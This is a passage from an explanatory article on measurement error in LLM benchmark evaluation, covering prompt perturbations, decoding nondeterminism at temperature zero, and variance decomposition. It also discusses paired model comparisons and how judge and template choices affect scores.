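| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |
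| *Average loss* | *3.8* | *4.3* | *1.9* | *0.3* |

The largest loss in a group doesn't represent the whole group well. The word-level group has six changes and the others have three each, so it has more chances to produce a large loss. The effects of its changes also vary widely. Typos lowered the eight models' scores by nearly 8 points on average, while spaces around punctuation lowered them by 0.7. On average, paraphrasing still lowered scores much less than word-level noise did, and it raised the scores of two Llama models.

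Other studies found larger losses from rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question and found significant declines. Some of the paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but in HellaSwag, one of their six benchmarks, the tested model has to choose the right continuation of a passage. If GPT-4o mini had already completed the passage, its addition could give away the answer or contradict it.

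Several of the largest score drops in Brittlebench probably have more to do with the answer format than with understanding the question. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, slightly below chance for four options. When the prompt also included solved examples, it scored 10.7%. Misunderstanding the questions should not by itself push the score that far below chance. The scoring filter read only answers inside a special tag, which the model may often have failed to produce.

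On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues explain that models copied damaged words such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then could not run. A human reader can still understand the altered request, but the changes corrupt text that the model needs to reproduce exactly.

GPT-5's losses also look oddly uniform. Apart from padding, each of the 12 changes lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, including adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2. The losses might reflect a real weakness of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but they could also come from something the altered runs had in common.

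When Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), a statistically significant difference. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning on altered questions slightly lower, so the alterations seem to affect the reasoning as well as the final answer.

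A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbours is enough to count, and Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were less than 2 points apart before any change. One such swap gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for padding with new lines, so the spaces usually swapped a pair or two and the new lines rearranged the ranking much more.

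Rankings look steadier in studies that cover more models. Lunardi and colleagues found them fairly stable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.997. High correlations are easier to get when models differ widely in ability, so close competitors could still swap places often.

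### Separating hard items from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in results comes from differences between items and how much comes from the alterations. Suppose a model answers two items under four conditions and scores 1 for each right answer.

| | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
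| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Let Y be one result, mᵢ the average for item i, and μ the overall average, here 0.75. Any result's distance from μ has two parts:

Y − μ = (Y − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − μ).

Square both sides and average over the whole table. The cross-term disappears because the distances from an item's own average add up to zero within each row. This leaves

Var(Y) = average of (Y − mᵢ)² + average of (mᵢ − μ)².

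The first term, the prompt part, measures how much results vary within an item. The second, the item part, measures how much the item averages differ. In the example, the prompt part is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 and the item part is 0.0625, so the prompt part is two thirds of the total variance of 0.1875. In Brittlebench, the prompt part was roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

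These shares are upper limits on the effect of the alterations, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. A single run records only 1 or 0, so if a model has a chance p of answering an item correctly under one condition, decoding noise adds p(1 − p) to the variance. For example, if a model has a 70% chance of success on an item under every condition, the alterations have no effect, but the item's row will still contain a mixture of ones and zeros, with a variance of about 0.2. The formula counts this variance as part of the prompt effect. Repeated runs under each condition would let an evaluator estimate the noise and subtract it. The problem is smaller for models whose output is nearly deterministic.

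Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the shares also depend on which alterations are in the set. Adding harsher alterations would increase the prompt share even if the model stayed the same.

### When averaging changes the estimand

Averaging works well against decoding noise because lucky and unlucky draws cancel out. But many alterations lower scores systematically, and averaging over them doesn't remove that loss. So even when the prompt accounts for much of the variation in scores, that alone isn't a good reason to average over many alterations.

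Let s be the model's accuracy on the original items. Suppose an alteration breaks a share b of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

s − b × s + r × (1 − s).

The average stays the same only if the number of broken answers, b × s, equals the number of repaired ones, r × (1 − s). This sometimes happens. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed about fifty answers per model on ARC-Challenge but left each model's accuracy nearly the same.

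Accuracy can change even when the share of right answers broken (b) equals the share of wrong answers repaired (r). If both are 10%, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 82%, because it has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. In Thakur and colleagues' tests of eight open models on three benchmarks, rewriting problems in the style of a computer program broke 41.2% of right answers and repaired 21.6% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to every model, one with 90% accuracy would fall to 55%, one with 20% would rise to 29%, and one with about 34% would stay the same. Averaging scores over such changes therefore narrows the gap between strong and weak models.

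The Brittlebench results show how much the average score depends on which alterations are included. Each row below averages the scores for a different set of alterations, giving each alteration equal weight.

| Items | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6% | 74.0% | 4.7 |
| Padding | 78.8% | 74.0% | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases | 78.5% | 69.0% | 9.6 |
| All 15 changes | 77.2% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
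| Typos | 74.4% | 64.7% | 9.7 |

Each row estimates a different quantity, so the rows would still differ with more draws. A difference large enough to change a headline score can account for very little of the variance. If average accuracy varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 5 points, that contributes only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, about 1% of the total for a model that gets half its answers right.

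Before averaging over alterations, an evaluator can count how many correct answers each one makes wrong and how many wrong answers it makes correct. If the two counts are close, the alteration mostly adds noise. If they are far apart, including the alteration changes the quantity being estimated, and the evaluator has to decide whether they want to measure the new quantity.

It often is when the aim is to predict performance for users, since users do make typos, but the amount of noise then has to be realistic. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far messier than most messages. Both Brittlebench and LANTERN's MMLU results show accuracy falling as typos become more common, so the score depends partly on the typo rate the evaluator chooses. If one message in ten were as messy as Brittlebench's, and accuracy fell by 8 points on those messages, expected accuracy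 would fall by 0.8 points overall. An evaluator who put typos in every item would overstate the effect tenfold.

The shift is a problem when the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of chemistry or skill at proofs, because a lower score could then reflect either less of that ability or more trouble reading garbled text. Under Li and Ni's rule, clean and misspelled items are then separate protocols. Option order is usually still a factor to average over, even if shuffling changes the score, because an evaluator can make all orders equally likely. The exceptions are items with options such as "all of the above", whose meaning depends on their position.

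Rewording questions can also help detect memorisation. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, its score on the original wording may be too high, and its score on reworded items may be closer to its real ability. Xiao and Cheng examined this using models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. But rewording can also make items harder. On HellaSwag, models that had not been trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version, as large a drop as for the models that had. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the drop of a clean base model from that of the model under test. The difference was 18.7 points on average for models trained on the test questions, and about −1 point for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. This correction needs a comparison model known not to have been trained on the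 test, which is hard to find for a commercial model with undisclosed training data.

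## Repeating the same prompt to measure decoding noise

To measure decoding noise, an evaluator keeps the template and items fixed and collects several answers to each exact input.

### What temperature does

At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word that could come next. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If token i has logit yᵢ and the temperature is T,

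P(token i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σ exp(yⱼ/T), summing over all tokens j.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits 2 and 1. The model picks the first token 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, this share approaches 100%. Decoding at temperature 0 is called greedy decoding. Each token affects the ones after it, so a single different choice early on can lead to a different answer.

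Greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gets one yes-or-no item right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Its average score is 50% at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 its answers look completely consistent, even though it assigns nearly equal probability to "yes" and "no" on both items.

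Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't accept it either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured variation between runs by having GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% in each run, and 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three.

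### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, at temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs on any of them. When the researchers ran Llama-3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical every time.

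The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, since a machine that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result.

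Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining noise to server load. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

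When the lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%, and describes a seed for each request that makes answers repeatable above temperature 0 as well. A seed reproduces only one draw, so an evaluator still needs several seeds to see how much the answers vary.

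Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much numerical differences change benchmark scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also varied the number format. BF16, a common choice, keeps far fewer digits than FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems.

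| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The model's responses changed much more than its scores. On MATH500, over 90% of its responses diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32.

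The responses diverge where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats temperature 0 as near-deterministic because only the few items with nearly tied options can change. This is reasonable for short answers, but the two DeepSeek models in the table write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and text that long nearly always contains a near tie.

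Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, although it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Otherwise, they recommend sampling several answers and reporting the mean with error bars. Users of a commercial service usually can't choose the number format, so only the second option is available to them.

### How often repeated runs change the winner

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every configuration 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and writing sonnets. They tested ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through several partial solutions, with GPT-4.1 Nano, and separately compared 12 models with direct prompts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat the second best in 77% of head-to-head runs. The best model beat the second best in 88%.

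With only one run of each of the two leading strategies, the better one would therefore have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not scoring better. If run scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each would raise its chance of scoring better to about 95%.

Potatmitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on a subset of strategies and tasks, and found that scores varied about as much between runs at 0 as at 0.7. The server effects described above could contribute to the variation at 0, and some strategies also include random choices.

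They also divided the variance of the individual item scores among several sources. Repeats accounted for only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, but this term only captures shifts that raise or lower a whole run. If a model gets one item right in one run and wrong in the next, most of that difference goes into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance in both comparisons. The remainder also includes other things, such as inconsistent grading by the judge model used for one of the tasks, so a quarter is better read as a rough upper limit on decoding noise than as an estimate of it.

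### Splitting the variance in two

The algebra that separated items from alterations in Brittlebench also separates items from draws. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting item i right with the prompt fixed, and let Y be the result of one draw, 1 or 0. Putting pᵢ in place of the item's average score, and averaging over all the items the benchmark could have contained, gives

Var(Y) = E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + Var(pᵢ).

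Wang calls the first term prediction variance and the second data variance. Prediction variance is the randomness in the model's answers to a given item. It is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and zero when the answer is always right or always wrong. Data variance arises because some items are harder than others, so a different set of items would give a different score.

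Now take K independent draws on each item and average them. The prediction variance of an item's average is K times smaller, but the data variance is unchanged because the item is equally hard each time. Averaging over N independently chosen items divides both by N, so the standard error of the score is

SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N].

Repetition shrinks only the prediction term. Adding items shrinks both.

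In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated the two variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model five times on each problem under each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3, and used LeetCode's own tests to check whether the programs passed. Under the more detailed prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had a data variance of 0.090 and a prediction variance of 0.064. For Qwen-Turbo, they were 0.218 and 0.011. With these values, the formula gives the following standard errors, in percentage points. The column for "these 99 problems" leaves out data variance.

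| Model | Draws per problem | These 99 problems | Similar new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-Turbo | unlimited | 0 | 4.7 |

To estimate the variances, an evaluator needs at least two draws per item. If a share p̂ of an item's K draws is right, that item's estimated prediction variance is p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The average over items is the estimate for the benchmark. The estimated data variance is the variance of p̂ across items minus the benchmark's estimated prediction variance divided by K. Without the subtraction, lucky and unlucky draws would make the items look more different in difficulty than they are.

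Wang shows that estimating decoding noise by computing one score per run and taking the variance of those scores wastes most of the data. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, this estimate had a variance about 500 times larger than an estimate from the individual items.

The formula also assumes the draws are independent. If a provider stores an answer and returns it again for the same input, the prediction variance will appear to be zero, so evaluators should turn off such caching.

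Yuan and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME'24 problems at temperature 0.7. Under BF16, average accuracy still varied between hardware set-ups, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.7 points for the two reasoning models. They attribute this largely to numerical precision. But by the same formula, if the prediction variance were 0.1, ordinary sampling would give a standard error of √(0.1/(30 × 16)), or 1.4 points. Rounding differences may well change some of the sampled answers, but they don't seem to add much to the noise that the usual standard error already covers.

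### What the spread between runs leaves out

People often repeat a benchmark a few times and report the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty. Every run uses the same items, so this figure contains no data variance. It measures how much the score varies between runs of the same benchmark, and it understates the uncertainty about the model's ability on similar questions.

In an extreme example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both always repeat their answers. Rerunning the test never changes the scores, so B always wins. But each model's number of right answers would have a standard deviation of about 5 across different sets of 100 questions, so B's lead could easily vanish on another set.

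An evaluator who reports the error for the same problems as if it were the error for new problems becomes more overconfident as more runs are averaged. In the table above, going from one draw to five reduces the error for Gemini 3 Flash from 2.5 points to 1.1 on the same 99 problems, but only from 3.9 to 3.2 for new problems.

Another mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. Five attempts at each of 99 problems give 495 results, and applying a standard formula for a proportion to all of them gives GPT-4.1 a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99. The 8.6-point interval is too narrow for new problems because five attempts at one problem provide much less information about ability than attempts at five different problems. It is too wide for the fixed set because the formula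 includes stable differences in difficulty between problems in the random variation.

The narrower interval is correct when only the fixed set of questions matters. Wang mentions a driving test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Most claims about a model's ability are about generalized accuracy.

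### Comparing two models on the same items

Data variance matters less when two models answer the same items, because both will tend to do worse on the hard ones. For results A and B on the same item,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance between two models' scores is positive when both tend to score lower on the same items. It reduces only the part of the variance of their score difference that comes from the choice of items, because decoding noise is independent between the models.

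Suppose half of a benchmark's 100 items are easy and half are hard. Model A has a 95% chance on each easy item and 15% on each hard one, and model B has 85% and 5%. Their expected scores are 55% and 45%. Each model has a data variance of 0.16 and a prediction variance of 0.0875, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Quantity | One draw per item | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|
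| Model A's score | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| A's lead over B, on different items | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| A's lead over B, on the same items | 4.2 | 0 |

The last figure is zero because A is exactly 10 points better on every item, so the choice of items has no effect on its lead. Real models have their own strengths and weaknesses, so some data noise remains.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the prediction noise in a paired comparison was usually larger than the data noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data was typically less than half of that from prediction. In those cases the data variance is less than a quarter of the prediction variance, so each model needs more than four draws per question before the choice of questions becomes the larger source of error.

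HumanEval, with its 164 programming tasks, shows how much this helps. A model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points on one run. For the difference between two such models, an unpaired test multiplies this by √2, and the usual 5% significance threshold is 1.96 times the result, or about 11 points. Wang gives these thresholds for typical pairs of models:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
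|---|---|
| Unpaired, one draw | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many draws | 8 points |
| Paired, one draw | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many draws | 2–4 points |

These are the smallest observed differences that would count as significant. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time, so detecting it reliably takes more data than the table suggests.

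Pairing requires the results for each item but no extra model calls. As a rule of thumb, Wang found that without repeated draws, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score on many benchmarks.

The gains can be larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The paired data error was about a sixth of the prediction error. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which was not statistically significant. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run, it was 3.5 standard errors. Averaging over checkpoints reduces the same kind of noise as repeating the prompt, although the checkpoints are slightly different models.

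Whether prediction noise exceeds data noise can depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The two yes-or-no items from earlier show how this can happen. At temperature 1, with 60% and 40% chances of a correct answer, the prediction variance is 0.24 and the data variance is 0.01. At temperature 0, the prediction variance is 0 and the data variance is 0.25. The total is 0.25 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 all of it is data variance, which repeating the prompts cannot reduce.

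With enough draws, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent across items, though it may still be too small to matter. In Wang's example, one model has 60% accuracy on every question and the other has 61%.

### Why repetition adds little to a single score

Zhou and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about repetition. They calculated the largest factor by which unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of one model's score. From the standard error formula, this is

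1 + prediction variance / data variance.

The median factor across 14 models was 1.34, leaving out two of the 16 because of inconsistent settings. Interval width depends on the square root of the variance, so a factor of 1.34 makes the interval at most 14% narrower. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest factor at 1.71, the limit was 23%. The reduction was small because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and repeating those problems produced almost no new information about the score.

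This is consistent with Wang's main finding. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to a single model's score, where the full spread in difficulty adds to the uncertainty, while Wang's finding concerns the difference between two models, where most of that spread cancels out. In the example with easy and hard items, unlimited draws reduce the standard error of model A's score by only a fifth, from 5.0 to 4.0 points, but reduce the standard error of its lead over B on the same items from 4.2 points to 0.

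Zhou and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature. Answers vary less at their setting of 0.3 than at 0.7 to 1, where Wang reports that prediction noise tends to dominate. They caution that their limits apply to one benchmark at one temperature, and that repetition would help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

Even with pairing and repeated runs, a small benchmark may not separate close competitors. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models in their ranking on the same problems, using all five runs, and could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs. The models in the other three pairs were about 7 to 8 points apart, and the widest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. With only 99 problems, a gap of that size can come from a few problems on which one model happens to be stronger, and more runs on the same problems won't change this.

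Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly to estimate the two variances. The pilot gives only a rough estimate. Using two runs on half of the problems, they predicted the limit on the other half with an average error of about 0.26, when the median limit was only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. This is accurate enough to distinguish a model like Qwen-Turbo, with a limit of 1.05, from one like Gemini 3 Flash, but not to choose the number of runs precisely.

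## Combining the sources of error and dividing a fixed budget

Data variance and prediction variance account for the error of a score from one fixed template. If the template is also chosen at random, it adds two more sources of error, and the evaluator must decide how to divide the available calls among items, templates and draws.

### The variance of a mean score

The result of one draw on one item under one template can be written as

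Y = μ + item effect + template effect + interaction + draw noise.

The item effect is how much easier or harder the item is than average. The template effect is how far the template raises or lowers the score across all items. The interaction is how the template's effect varies by item, since a template can help on some items and hurt on others. Draw noise is the random variation in a single answer. Each part averages zero and varies independently of the rest.

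Suppose an evaluator runs N items under each of V templates, with R draws each time. The mean score then averages N item effects, V template effects, NV interactions and NVR draws. Averaging independent values divides their variance by their number, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

Var(mean score) = item/N + template/V + interaction/(NV) + draw/(NVR),

where each word stands for that source's variance component.

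In this example, the variance components are 0.12 for items, 0.0009 for templates, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.06 for draws. They add up to about 0.21, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result for a model with 70% accuracy. The template component is small, but its square root is 0.03, so a typical template moves the whole score by 3 points. The table gives each term of the formula in hundred-thousandths and the standard error in percentage points.

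| Design | Calls | Item | Template | Interaction | Draw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 template, 1 draw | 200 | 60 | 90 | 15 | 30 | 4.4 |
| 200 items, 1 template, 10 draws | 2,000 | 60 | 90 | 15 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 200 items, 10 templates, 1 draw | 2,000 | 60 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 items, 1 template, 1 draw | 2,000 | 6 | 90 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 items split among 10 templates | 2,000 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4 |

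Drawing ten samples per item from one template takes ten times as many calls as drawing one, and barely reduces the error in the score. Spreading the same ten calls over ten templates reduces it far more. Whatever the sizes of the error components, a fixed number of calls per item gives the same draw term whether the evaluator repeats a prompt or changes the template, but only changing the template reduces the template and interaction terms. Repeating the identical prompt is still useful for measuring decoding noise, or when the template is fixed.

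With 2,000 items and one template, the true standard error is 3.2 points. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item results by √N, gives 1.0 points. It misses the template term because results from one template contain no information about how the model would score with another.

In the last design, each item appears under only one template, so each template gets 200 items. If the evaluator instead drew a new template for every item from a very large pool, the template term would also fall to nearly zero. The standard error would then be 1.0, and the usual formula would be correct.

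Messing found intervals that were too narrow in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these comparisons under five templates, and Messing used the average over all judges and templates as the target. With one judge and one template, nominal 95% intervals covered the target reasonably often at 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time at 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval without moving its centre closer to the target.

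### Random and fixed factors

A factor is random if the evaluator wants the result to hold for levels other than the ones used, and fixed if only those levels matter. Messing treats items and templates as random, but temperature and the choice of model as fixed, because evaluators usually choose the judge model and temperature deliberately. Adding items or draws doesn't reduce the effect of a fixed choice, so Messing recommends reporting how the score changes with it.

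If only the given benchmark matters, the items are fixed and the item term drops out. The interaction stays, because a different template would help and hurt different items in that benchmark. If the template is fixed instead, the template term drops out and the interaction becomes part of each item's difficulty, so only more items reduce it. For the same designs, the standard errors are then:

| Design | These items, other templates | New items, this template |
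|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 template, 1 draw | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 200 items, 1 template, 10 draws | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 200 items, 10 templates, 1 draw | 1.2 | – |
| 2,000 items, 1 template, 1 draw | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 items split among 10 templates | 1.2 | – |

With both fixed, the only error left comes from random variation between draws. For 200 items, the standard error is 1.7 points with one draw per item and 0.5 with ten.

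NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3 (2026), covers the same choice for items. NIST ran 22 models on three benchmarks and compared ways of calculating intervals. The usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself but valid for accuracy on similar questions in general. In that case, running more trials per item narrows the interval.

A generalized linear mixed model narrowed it further. The model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, and estimates everything together. It relies on more assumptions than a plain average, though there are some ways to check them.

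The model also estimates data variance and prediction variance separately. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task had less variation between repeated results on the same question but more variation between questions. Adding questions would therefore reduce error more on the table task, and repeated draws would reduce it more on the logic task.

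In a paired comparison of two models, template effects cancel out as item effects do, except to the extent that a template favours one model. Messing estimated the size of this effect for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, from 22,198 trials of 17 models. The "templates" were six harnesses, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone adds about 5 points of standard error to the gap between two models tested under one harness.

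The leaderboard's published intervals, which cover only variation between reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. The wider intervals are right for the claim that one model is the better agent in general. They are too wide for the claim that it scores higher under the leaderboard's named harness, because that claim holds the harness fixed.

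### Estimating the components from a pilot

Nobody knows the components in advance, so Messing estimates them with a two-stage method from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement developed for exams with human graders. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, teaches the same method for deciding how many items and raters a test needs.

The first stage is a small pilot that tests every item with every template, judge and temperature under consideration, with some repeats. A mixed model fitted to the results estimates a variance for each source and for each pair of sources. In the second stage, the evaluator uses the formula with those variances to calculate the standard error of many possible designs, works out what each would cost, and picks one. In Messing's simulations under the default assumptions, this procedure always identified the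 most useful single change.

Caching can spoil the pilot's repeated calls. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a judging experiment in which 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned stored answers. The caching was found from the response identifiers in the logs.

Messing applied the method to 200 MMLU questions, with four templates, three models, three temperatures and eight draws. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean score. The interaction between question and model accounted for 10.5%, the choice of model for 6.7%, and all prompt terms together for 2.7%. Average accuracy under the four templates ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

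Messing then compared three ways to use the same number of calls. The first asked each question three times under one template. The second asked as many questions as possible once each, also under one template. The third, based on the pilot, started with 30 questions, added the other 170, and only then added templates. The first plan's errors were 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the third's. The second plan did well until it ran out of questions. After that, its error stayed the same, while the third plan's error fell to about half that level.

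Templates can halve the error despite accounting for only 2.7% of the variance, probably because Messing measured the error against accuracy on the same 200 questions. Once a plan has used all of them, the item term is gone and templates make up much of the remaining error. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions should not expect the same gain. The 2.7% share is for four templates. With one template it would be about 10%, and removing all of it would cut the standard error by only 5%.

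### Why Brittlebench's prompt share is larger

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single answers, while Messing divides the variance of the mean. Messing's 2.7% therefore does not contradict the prompt share of roughly half that they found for most open models. The worked example shows how much this difference matters. The last column is for 200 items, four templates and eight draws.

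| Component | Share of one answer's variance | Share of the mean's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 57% | 69% |
| Template | 0.4% | 26% |
| Interaction | 14% | 4% |
| Draw | 28% | 1% |

Brittlebench's prompt part corresponds to the template, interaction and draw components together, which here make up 43% of the variance of one answer. Most of that 43% is interaction and draw noise, which nearly disappears when averaged over many items. The template component is a tiny share of the variance of one answer but a large share of the variance of the mean, because adding items doesn't reduce it.

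Messing's share is far below the 26% in the table because the four MMLU templates gave such similar averages and because many of Brittlebench's alterations are harsher than a new instruction. Brittlebench's figure is relevant to how often a particular answer would change, while Messing's is relevant to how far to trust the average.

### When the choice of judge dominates

Templates also mattered little in Messing's safety test, but the judge models mattered a lot. The test used AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that checks responses for safety violations on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four AI systems. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly on borderline cases.

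The judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean. Disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%, and the judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Messing then projected the standard error for 360 designs. Moving from one judge and one template to three of each would lower it by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using three judges, five templates and eight repeats would lower it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the original design.

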